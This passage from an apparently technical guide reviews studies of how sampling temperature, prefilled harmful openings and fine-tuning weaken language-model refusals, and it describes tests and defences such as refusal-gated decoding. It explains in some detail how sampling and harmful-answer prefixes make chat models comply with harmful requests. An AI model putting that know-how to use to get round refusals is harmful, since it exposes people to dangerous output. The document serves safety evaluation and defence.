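The exchange matters because invented facts are harder to detect than repetition. A simple program can find a repeated sentence, but finding an invented name takes a reference list or a reader who knows the subject. A lower loop rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a new temperature is better. The tester should also ask questions with known answers at both settings, and count correct, wrong and repeated answers separately. Some questions should have no answer, such as a request for the works of an author who doesn't exist. Ivgi and colleagues used such questions and found that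 Pythia models never declined to answer, and that the larger ones invented more.

### Choosing a temperature and a cut-off

At temperatures up to 1, the developer's recommended truncation is a sound default, and changing it is unlikely to improve a model that already writes coherently. If the text is incoherent, lowering the temperature is the first thing to try. For facts, code and calculations, there is rarely a reason to go above 1.

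Someone who wants more variety than temperature 1 gives can try min-p at 0.05 or 0.1, or nucleus (top-p) sampling at 0.9 or below. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining min-p with other truncation rules, so top-k and top-p should be off when min-p is on.

The tester should raise the temperature in steps of about 0.1, because text quality can collapse suddenly. In the second human study, moving from a top-p of 0.9 to 0.95 at temperature 2 cut the quality score from 7.37 to 1.37. At each step, the tester should generate replies as long as those in real use and read them to the end, since a short sample may finish before the first bad token appears. A higher temperature may also affect refusals, which need a separate test.

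## Testing whether refusals hold at the chosen settings

A single refusal may be only the most likely of several replies the model could have given. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time at the chosen settings. A tester who sends the request ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing only refusals, but if 1,000 people send it, about 50 will get some other reply.

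A 2023 study reported that changing only the decoding settings made open-weight chat models refuse far less often, according to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026). Later measurements mostly show smaller effects, and some show none.

### How often the same request gets a different label

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

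The label changed at least once for 18 per cent of requests with Gemma 3 12B and for 26 to 28 per cent with the other three models. This share grows with the number of replies, so it can be high even when changes are rare. If every request got its usual label 99 per cent of the time, 18 per cent of requests would still show at least one change in 20 replies.

The count also treats a move from refusal to a partial answer like a move to full compliance. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average share of requests with a change fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. At least one of the 20 replies complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13 per cent. In half of those, the model complied about every second time or more often, so many of the changes came from requests that the models were quite willing to answer. Requests for copyrighted text were by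 far the least stable group, and requests about self-harm the most stable. (The counts in this breakdown don't fit the paper's totals, so the ranking is safer to use than the percentages.)

The next table gives the share of requests whose label changed among the five replies at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
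| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Labels became less stable as the temperature rose, but the models did not comply more. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 per cent, compared with an average of about 6 per cent over all four temperatures, estimated from the figures for the separate models. Larsen suggests that some of the text at temperature 1.0 was too incoherent to help anyone. Sampling without truncation can produce such text, but the judge had no label for it, so the explanation remains a guess.

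Stability is therefore a poor substitute for safety. A model that complied with every request every time would have a perfect stability score.

### Changes at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same reply each time, yet 5 to 12 per cent of requests changed label at temperature 0. Some of these changes occurred because the models' replies differed between runs. Llama 3.1 8B wrote identical text in all five runs for 73 per cent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 per cent. A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles different batches, which changes the rounding slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can decide which one greedy decoding picks.

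The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, caused some of the changes too. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 requests, yet the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9. Those 9 are a ninth of the 81 changes recorded for Qwen at temperature 0, and the judge's true share may be larger because this check only works where all five texts match exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge was inconsistent on 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the inconsistency.

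### What happens to greedy refusals at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues, who also propose a defence called refusal-gated decoding, tested much higher temperatures than Larsen did. They gave seven open-weight models 1,300 harmful and 1,350 harmless requests. They first recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They used a vote of three safety classifiers to decide whether each reply was a refusal, and a separate program to flag incoherent text.

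At temperature 2, the models kept an average of 91.9 per cent of their refusals under greedy decoding, with a range from 84.0 to 97.9 per cent across models and test sets. Incoherent replies counted as lost refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of the refused requests got at least one coherent reply that didn't refuse among the ten samples.

The table shows these results alongside the share of all harmful requests that each model refused. The last two columns are averages across the three test sets, weighted by the number of harmful requests in each.

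| Model | Refused requests with a non-refusal in ten samples, T = 1 | The same, T = 2 | Harmful requests refused, greedy | Harmful requests refused, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 86.7% | 80.8% |
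| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 78.5% | 76.0% |

The two halves of the table look very different because the first half counts changes in one direction only. It includes only requests that greedy decoding refused, so it leaves out harmful requests that greedy decoding answered and sampling refused. The score therefore starts at 100 per cent, and sampling can only lower it. For the same reason, pupils picked for a perfect mark on one test will, on average, do worse on the next, even if they know just as much.

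Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful requests. In an average run at temperature 2, it no longer refused about 75 of these, but it did refuse about 40 others that it had answered under greedy decoding. This was a net loss of 35 refusals, or 2.7 percentage points. The average net loss across the seven models was 3.5 points.

Some of the lost refusals were also of harmless requests, so losing them did no harm. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,107 requests under greedy decoding, 88 of which are labelled harmless in the test sets. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0 per cent of the harmless requests in one set under greedy decoding and 76.6 per cent at temperature 2, so the higher temperature made it more useful on that set.

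The one-way figures are still useful to someone about to raise the temperature of a working system, who wants to know which refusals might disappear. New refusals elsewhere don't cancel out a harmful reply. The figures at temperature 1 probably matter more, since many systems run at that setting. A temperature of 2 is rare in practice, and was usable here only because truncation kept most of the text coherent. With its default truncation, Llama-3.1-8B wrote incoherent text in 99.97 per cent of a pilot test at that temperature, so the researchers gave it a stricter truncation rule.

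The lost refusals were also concentrated on certain requests. At temperature 2, 6.2 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to harmful requests it had refused were coherent non-refusals. If every request had carried the same risk, 47 per cent of them would have had at least one such reply in ten samples, but only about a quarter did. A test on a few flagrant requests may therefore miss the ones at risk, which are probably closer to the borderline.

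### Reasoning, fine-tuned and coding models

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect in two small reasoning models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both became less safe as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made little difference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests that got five safe replies out of five fell from 30 per cent to less than 20 per cent at a temperature of 1.2.

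A measure that requires five safe replies to a request can fall even if the average reply is just as safe. Suppose greedy decoding gives the same reply to a request every time, and that reply is safe for 90 per cent of requests. Then 90 per cent of requests get five safe replies. If sampling instead gives each reply an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe, the average is unchanged, but only 59 per cent of requests get five safe replies. The researchers report that the average fell too, so some of the effect is real, but the drop in the five-reply measure probably overstates it.

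At its developer's settings, DeepSeek-R1 gave safe replies 93.7 per cent of the time on a set of 60 requests, but all five replies were safe for only 78.3 per cent of the requests. For Kimi k1.5, the figures were 72.7 and 41.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also list results for greedy decoding, but these come from a larger set of 310 requests, so comparing the two sets of results wouldn't isolate the effect of sampling.

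Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that the effect of temperature depended on the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary, harmless instructions, made five copies of each version with different random seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. In every comparison, the Llama models fulfilled more of the requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no discernible difference.

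Even in Llama, the effect of temperature was small compared with the variation between copies. Two copies that differed only in random seed fulfilled 73 and 82 per cent of the unsafe requests after four passes over the same data. The ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one copy could have reached the opposite conclusion. Fine-tuning weakened refusals far more than temperature did.

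In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoding settings affect harmfulness and found almost no effect. They used an optimisation program to vary the temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty of ten models to make their replies to harmful programming requests as harmful as possible. Harmfulness mostly fluctuated around its level in the first trial, with small increases at best and none for Gemma 2.

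This is evidence against a large, easily found effect in those ten models. It is weaker evidence that no harmful setting exists, because the program made only ten attempts per model to explore four settings at once. The researchers also reached the models through OpenRouter, so the result depends on whether every host applied the settings it received.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. In the seven-model comparison, the net loss at temperature 2 ranged from about 1 point for Gemma-4-12B to almost 9 for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model. A tester can't assume that a bigger or newer model will keep refusing more reliably. Some of the fine-tuned models also have few refusals left to lose, because they already fulfil three quarters of unsafe requests.

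The choice of measure matters about as much. A short search like that of Al-Kaswan and colleagues can easily miss a net change of 3 or 4 points, whereas counting the requests that produce at least one bad reply in ten or 20 picks up rare events and gives a much larger number. Definitions of harm also differ. Al-Kaswan and colleagues treat an answer with a warning as harmful, and they measure whether a model complies, so broken malware counts the same as working malware. Islam and colleagues tested 18 models on harmful requests in Bengali and English. They counted 53.6 per cent of replies as unsafe when they included partial answers and 14.7 per cent when they did not.

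For reasoning models, the researcher has to decide whether to judge the chain of thought as well as the final answer. On one of the two test sets in *SAFECHAIN*, 22.4 per cent of replies combined unsafe reasoning with a safe final answer. The unsafe reasoning can do harm only if the service shows it to users.

Judges differ even on the same text. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1 per cent of replies, and for Llama 3.1 8B, labels changed in 32 per cent of requests under one judge and 27 per cent under the other. Islam and colleagues compared their own judge with two widely used safety classifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.67 for one classifier and 0.01 for the other.

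A judge that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" can make refusals appear to break down at high temperature when they mostly hold. Howard and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. A list of known refusal openings matched 72.5 per cent of its replies at temperature 1 and 47.3 per cent at temperature 2, but the share that the classifiers accepted as refusals fell only from about 96 to 92.5 per cent. The model was still refusing, but in less usual words. When Jiang and colleagues compared four methods with human labels for reasoning models, phrase matching was the least accurate, at 70 per cent, while the best classifier reached 88 per cent.

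Incoherent output can bias the results in either direction. A judge with no label for it may classify nonsense as a refusal, which makes a high temperature look safe. If the researcher counts only coherent refusals, the same output makes the model look less safe. Up to 7.2 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's replies in one group at temperature 2 were incoherent, so part of its 9-point loss came from text that neither refused nor helped.

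### The case for testing at temperature 0

Islam and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0 because this separates a model's policy from sampling noise. The argument is sound for their purpose, since they wanted to know whether the wording of a request changes the reply, and random variation would have blurred the comparison. Temperature 0 also reduces the need for repeated sampling. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply at temperature 0 matched the majority label of five replies for 98.7 per cent of requests, compared with 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

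A model's policy is best understood as a set of probabilities, and greedy decoding reveals only the most likely token at each step. Two models can both refuse a request at temperature 0 even though, at temperature 1, one would refuse it 99 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The bootstrap intervals that Islam and colleagues report don't capture this difference, because they estimate how much the result might change with other requests, not with other replies to the same requests.

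Temperature 0 is therefore the right setting for a release test only if the system will run at temperature 0, and even then repeating the test a few times is worthwhile. It is still a useful baseline for comparing models or versions of a prompt. If a hosted model no longer accepts a temperature, the tester has to sample repeatedly at the default.

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical systems. There is good evidence that they make replies steadier, but compliance was lowest at temperature 1 in the same data, and some models loop at low temperatures. A low temperature may well be sensible if the tester has checked for both compliance and looping.

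### Setting up the test

The test should use the exact settings of the intended system, including truncation, penalties, the system prompt, the chat template and the limit on reply length. The length limit matters because some replies begin with a refusal and then help, or begin to help and then refuse. Howard and colleagues stopped every reply at 128 tokens, which is too short to catch many of these. If users can change the settings, Fraser and colleagues advise testing the full range available to users, including extreme combinations. Someone who controls the software can reduce that work by limiting the range.

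The test should include clearly harmful requests, borderline requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without the harmless requests, a setting that makes the model refuse everything would get a perfect score. Established test sets are a reasonable source, supplemented by requests that fit the system's subject and languages.

Each reply needs three separate labels, because refusal, harm and incoherence don't line up neatly.

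| Reply to a harmful request | Refusal? | Harmful? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests a source of help | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declines, then gives the instructions anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misreads the request and answers something innocent | No | No | Yes |
| Gives working instructions with a warning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strings unrelated words together | No | No | No |

For a reasoning model, the chain of thought and the final answer should get separate labels. The judge should run at temperature 0 if its host allows it, and the tester should have it label some replies twice to measure how often it contradicts itself. People then need to check a sample from every setting, because a judge that labels ordinary refusals correctly may mislabel the odd wording that a high temperature produces. Howard and colleagues found that their classifiers agreed with the majority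 of three annotators on 45 of 50 replies, and all five errors were replies wrongly labeled as refusals. The annotators were three of the researchers, and the sample left out incoherent text, so agreement might be lower in a harder test.

### How many replies to sample

Larsen bases the sample-size advice on how often the majority label from a few replies matches that from a full set of five at one temperature. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

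| Temperature | One reply per request | Three replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen therefore recommends one reply at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when a test mixes temperatures. This is enough to find a model's usual reply, but not for a safety test, where the unusual reply matters. If a model complies with a request in 4 of 20 replies, the majority label is still a refusal, and a larger sample only makes the tester more confident of that label.

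A better basis for choosing the number of replies is the chance of seeing at least one failure, as with rare sampler faults. Ten replies have an 89 per cent chance of including a failure if the failure rate is 20 per cent, but only a 40 per cent chance if it is 5 per cent. Reaching a 95 per cent chance at the 5 per cent rate takes 59 replies. After $n$ replies with no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 5 per cent after 60 clean replies to one request.

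Few people can afford 60 replies to every request, and for an overall failure rate they don't need them. With $M$ requests and $n$ replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the failure rate differs between requests and $\sigma_w^2$ how much replies to the same request vary. More replies shrink only the second term, while more requests shrink both. Suppose a model never fails on 90 per cent of requests and fails half the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 5 per cent. With 2,000 replies to spend, one reply to each of 2,000 requests gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point either way. Ten replies to each of 200 requests give about 2.2 points, but they also show which requests are at risk, which single replies can't.

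A reasonable compromise is to sample ten replies to each of several hundred requests, then 60 or more to the few requests where a single failure would be serious. If the first round finds failures, sampling more replies to those requests will show how common the failures are.

The interval has to account for the grouping of replies by request. Ten replies to one request are not independent, and a formula that treats them as independent would give 1 point instead of 2.2 in the example above. The simplest remedy is a bootstrap over requests. A program draws requests at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping all the replies to each request together, until it has as many requests as the original set. It then calculates the failure rate. It repeats both steps several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of these rates.

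### Comparing old settings with new ones

To test a change to a setting in a working system, the tester should run the same requests under the old and new settings. The report should give refusals lost, refusals gained and the net change, separately for harmful and harmless requests. The tester should also run the old settings twice to measure how many labels change when nothing else does, since Larsen's results at temperature 0 show that some do. If 6 per cent of requests change label between two runs of the old settings and 7 per cent change between old and new, there is little sign that the new setting had an effect.

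An average can still hide a serious failure, so a person should read every reply that the judge labels harmful. A net loss of half a point might come from partial answers about song lyrics, or from one detailed answer to a request that the system must never fulfil. It is best to decide which requests the system must never fulfil before the test begins, so that the results don't influence the decision.

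A pass applies only to the model and settings tested. A model needs a new test after fine-tuning, even if the new data are harmless. Copies that differ only in their random seed can behave differently, so the test has to use the copy that will be deployed.

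## Keeping refusals intact when sampling is random

If a test shows that the model refuses less often at a higher temperature, the operator can lower the temperature or protect refusals in some other way. Most protections act on the first few tokens of a reply, because safety training changes those far more than the rest.

### Why the opening tokens matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their base versions, which have no safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training usually finishes a refusal once the opening is there. When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69 to 2 per cent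 for Llama and from 85 to 1 per cent for Gemma.

They also gave the chat and base versions the same harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chat model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the base model's. $D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so a chat model that does not refuse in those first tokens continues much as its base model would. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 42 per cent of the time.

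The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the probability of the opening, which a higher temperature can easily raise. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1, and the only alternative is a refusal. At temperature 2, the odds against the harmful opening fall from 999:1 to about 32:1, so about 3 per cent of replies begin with it.

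Qi and colleagues attribute the shallow effect to how developers train refusals. People don't naturally write examples that begin to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

Researchers tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, its failure rate fell from 42 to 3 per cent. The success rate of an attack that samples replies at varying temperatures, top-k and top-p values fell from 55 to 11 per cent. About half the examples were ordinary refusals from the first token, so training the model to refuse partway through an answer may not explain the whole gain.

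Newer training methods can also suppress unsafe tokens later in a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 2.7 times as much as the standard form did. Models therefore differ in how much the safety of a reply depends on its opening.

### A refusal before its first word

Howard and colleagues found that the activations at the last token of the prompt already predict whether the model will refuse under greedy decoding. They trained a simple classifier on these activations for each of their seven models. The classifier correctly ranks a request that the model refuses against one that it answers more than 99 per cent of the time. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's assessment of harm is clearest at the template markers that open its turn and much less clear in the text it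 generates.

The wording of the refusal appears in later layers. For 17 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B generated with greedy decoding, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", the researchers converted the activations at each of the model's 28 layers into a ranking of possible next tokens. At the position where the model wrote "sorry", that token ranked first in none of the replies at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23.

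They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, to find features associated with refusal openings. At temperature 1, one such feature in the last layer was active at 49 per cent of the first four token positions, compared with 41 per cent at temperature 2. Comparable features unrelated to refusal hardly changed.

Most of the difference came from replies that did not repeat the greedy opening. On harmful requests that greedy decoding had refused with a standard opening, 57 per cent of samples at temperature 2 repeated its first four tokens, 19 per cent used a different known refusal opening, and 24 per cent matched no known opening. The feature was active at 26 per cent of positions in replies with a different known opening, compared with 56 per cent in those that repeated the greedy one.

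The researchers chose these features because they accompany standard refusal wording, so the features will probably weaken somewhat when the wording changes. The experiment doesn't establish that weaker features cause the model to comply. But temperature can't affect the activations at the end of the prompt, because the model computes them before the program draws any token. A program can therefore check what greedy decoding would do and still sample at a high temperature.

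### Refusal-gated decoding step by step

The defence that Howard and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. The program processes the prompt once and keeps the calculations in the key-value cache.
2. It starts a greedy reply and compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The text passes if it could still become a listed opening or already begins with one.
3. If the text fails, the program discards it and samples a fresh reply from the prompt at the chosen temperature.
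4. If the text still passes when the reply ends or reaches the length limit, the user receives the greedy refusal.

Suppose the list contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A greedy reply that starts "I can" still passes, because it could become "I cannot". If the next word is "help", the reply no longer matches either phrase, and the program starts again with random sampling.

The real lists combine a standard set of openings, a few the researchers wrote by hand, and 2 to 20 that they learned for each model. They kept a learned opening only if at least 98 per cent of the calibration replies that began with it were refusals. "I can help" can't meet this standard, even though some refusals begin that way.

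The greedy text is discarded so that the fresh sample doesn't reuse its opening. Every request that the gate releases therefore gets a reply from exactly the same distribution as it would without the gate, and the only difference is a short delay.

### How well the gate works

At temperature 2, the seven models kept an average of 98.3 per cent of their greedy refusals with the gate, up from 91.9 per cent without it. The share of refused requests that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples ranged across models from 14.5 to 38.2 per cent without the gate and from 1.5 to 11.9 per cent with it.

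For requests that the model doesn't refuse, the gate increased the median time to a complete reply by 2.2 to 4.3 per cent. Writing a full greedy reply first nearly doubled that time and preserved no more refusals. The probe used one to three extra tokens on average, so the relative delay should be smaller for replies longer than the 128 tokens allowed in the tests.

The remaining losses come mostly from refusals with unusual openings. The gate missed 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, many of which deflect the request before declining it. When the program sampled new responses to those requests, the model still refused about four times in five, so it lost only 4.3 per cent of its refusals overall. The gate missed only 2.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, but 40 per cent of the new responses to those requests were not refusals.

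A looser gate can preserve more refusals, but it can also reduce the share of requests that the model handles correctly. Howard and colleagues tried a version for Llama that steers the probe towards a refusal whenever refusal openings hold at least 5 per cent of the next-token probability. On one test set it kept 99.3 per cent of refusals, compared with 98.5 per cent for the ordinary gate. On another, where the ordinary gate already kept every refusal, the share of requests handled correctly fell from 89 to 84 per cent, presumably because the model refused more harmless ones.

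### Skipping the probe

A second version of the gate reads the activations at the end of the prompt and skips the probe when the answer is clear. It computes a refusal score

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

from the activations $h$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ learned from 1,000 of the model's greedy replies. If the score is below a low threshold, the program samples at once. If it is above a high threshold, the program returns the greedy reply, even if its opening isn't on the list. Scores in between go through the ordinary gate.

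The researchers set the low threshold so that at most 0.5 per cent of refusals in a calibration set would skip the gate. For the high threshold, at least 98 per cent of the additional replies it caught had to be refusals. No value met that standard for Llama, so its version uses only the low threshold. A mistake at the high threshold reduces variety but doesn't cause a needless refusal, because the user gets the reply that greedy decoding would have produced.

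This version kept an average of 98.1 per cent of refusals at temperature 2 and added at most 0.5 per cent to median latency. For six of the seven models, however, the researchers computed the activations beforehand, so the latency figures exclude the time needed to read them. On Llama, where the server read them while processing the prompt, the total delay was 0.2 per cent. The method needs a separate classifier for each model and serving software that exposes the activations.

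### Capping the temperature

A temperature cap needs no extra software. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 kept 96.8 per cent of the refusals given under greedy decoding, averaged in the same way as the gate's results, so a cap of 1 would achieve about three quarters of the gate's gain at temperature 2. For Llama, the cap would achieve nearly all of the gain, keeping 98.7 per cent of refusals compared with 98.9 per cent for the gate.

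Harmless replies lose the variety that a higher temperature would have added. Temperatures above 1 rarely improve the text, so for many systems this loss is small. The gate matters most to an operator who has a good reason to sample at 1.5 or 2.

It can also help at temperature 1. Among requests that each model refused, it cut the share with at least one non-refusal in ten samples from 16.9 to 4.8 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B and from 17.2 to 9.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

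### Screening prompts and steering the first tokens

Howard and colleagues also tested three classifiers that screen each prompt and send suspicious ones to greedy decoding. Two of them, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, are separate models that each ran on a second graphics chip. The third, a truncated polynomial classifier (TPC), uses the target model's own activations.

The classifiers classify the request rather than the model's likely reply, so they also flag harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Of the requests in one test set that Llama would have answered, TPC sent 77 per cent to greedy decoding. These users still get an answer, but without the variety the operator wanted. If the operator blocked flagged requests instead, harmless ones would be refused needlessly, though blocking could also stop harmful requests that the model would answer.

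Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, change the probabilities of the opening tokens directly. They fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, which makes the copy an "expert" in refusing. For the first few tokens, the program considers only candidates that rank highly in both models and scores each one as

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\left(p'(x) - p(x)\right)$$

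before rescaling. Here $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ the expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the original model gives a refusing token 0.3 and a complying one 0.6, while the expert gives them 0.4 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 3$, the scores become 0.6 and 0.3, so a modest difference between the models reverses the choice. After the first few tokens, the original model continues alone. Steering the whole reply would take longer and could make the model too cautious.

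The table compares these methods on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2. The percentages of requests are averages over the three test sets, weighted by size. The added latency applies to requests that the model answers under greedy decoding.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Answerable requests sent to greedy decoding | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 76.0% | 91.8% | None | None |
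| Llama Guard 4 | 78.0% | 91.7% | 6.6% | About 12% |
| Shieldstral | 78.4% | 91.7% | 19.4% | About 1.5% |
| TPC | 78.3% | 91.9% | 21.0% | About 1% |
| Refusal gate | 80.1% | 90.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Gate with activation reading | 79.9% | 91.1% | At most 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 94.6% | 65.4% | None, but it steers every opening | 4.0% |

SafeDecoding refused far more harmful requests than greedy decoding did (78.5 per cent), but it left about a third of the harmless requests unanswered. Xu and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness on five older models. Part of the difference may come from the expert model, which Howard and colleagues borrowed from Llama 3 because no official one existed for Llama 3.1. The test sets also contain many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so needless refusals would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

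### Deciding before the chain of thought

The gate's tests ran with reasoning switched off. A reasoning model usually starts with a chain of thought rather than a refusal, so a gate that checks only the first tokens would probably release nearly every request.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a training method called PreSafe in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They found that a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 failed to refuse 71 per cent of harmful requests in one test set when it reasoned and 3 per cent when it didn't. Switching reasoning off is a poor remedy because it lowered the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 19 per cent.

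PreSafe starts with a safer teacher, such as the same model with reasoning off. A small classifier learns which requests the teacher refuses, then assigns a refusal probability $r'$ to each request in a larger training set. During training, a temporary layer predicts this probability from the reasoning model's activations before the chain of thought. If its prediction is $r$, the total penalty is

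$$L = L_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,\left[r' \log r + (1 - r')\log(1 - r)\right]$$

The first term trains the model on example replies that refuse harmful requests immediately and answer harmless ones with a full chain of thought. The second pushes information about the refusal into the model's early activations. The developers then remove the temporary layer, so PreSafe adds no latency.

At a temperature of 0.6, six reasoning models failed to refuse 51 to 64 per cent of a set of disguised harmful requests before PreSafe training, and 14 to 25 per cent after it. One model trained only on the example replies still failed to refuse 54 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under the full method, so the temporary layer contributed most of the gain. Needless refusals on 500 ordinary requests rose in four models and fell in two, with final rates of 7 to 14 per cent.

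PreSafe's protection weakens as sampling becomes more random. Chen and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k in two of the trained models, and temperature had the largest effect. On the disguised prompts, failures rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. The comparison covers only trained models, so we can't tell from it whether PreSafe changed their sensitivity to temperature. An operator running such a model at 1.0 can't rely on the results at 0.6.

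### Limits of the gate

The gate preserves mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. On one test set, it lowered the share of harmless requests that Gemma-4-E4B answered at temperature 2 from 76.6 to 68.5 per cent, below the share it answered under greedy decoding. The gate keeps every greedy refusal it detects, while random sampling adds a few new refusals among the other requests.

The gate also adds no protection when the greedy reply is already harmful. If greedy decoding doesn't refuse a harmful request, the gate nearly always releases it to ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B fails to refuse more than a fifth of harmful requests under greedy decoding. Preventing those replies takes better refusal training or a separate filter.

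An operator should relearn and retest the list of openings after changing the model or adding a language. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, and a list learned from English replies may miss refusals in other languages.

Finally, the gate works only if operators keep it. Where a host fixes the temperature, customers can't run the greedy probe, so the host would have to install it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the gate out. Protection built into the weights is harder to omit, but fine-tuning can remove it. In tests by Qi and colleagues, six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 88 per cent.
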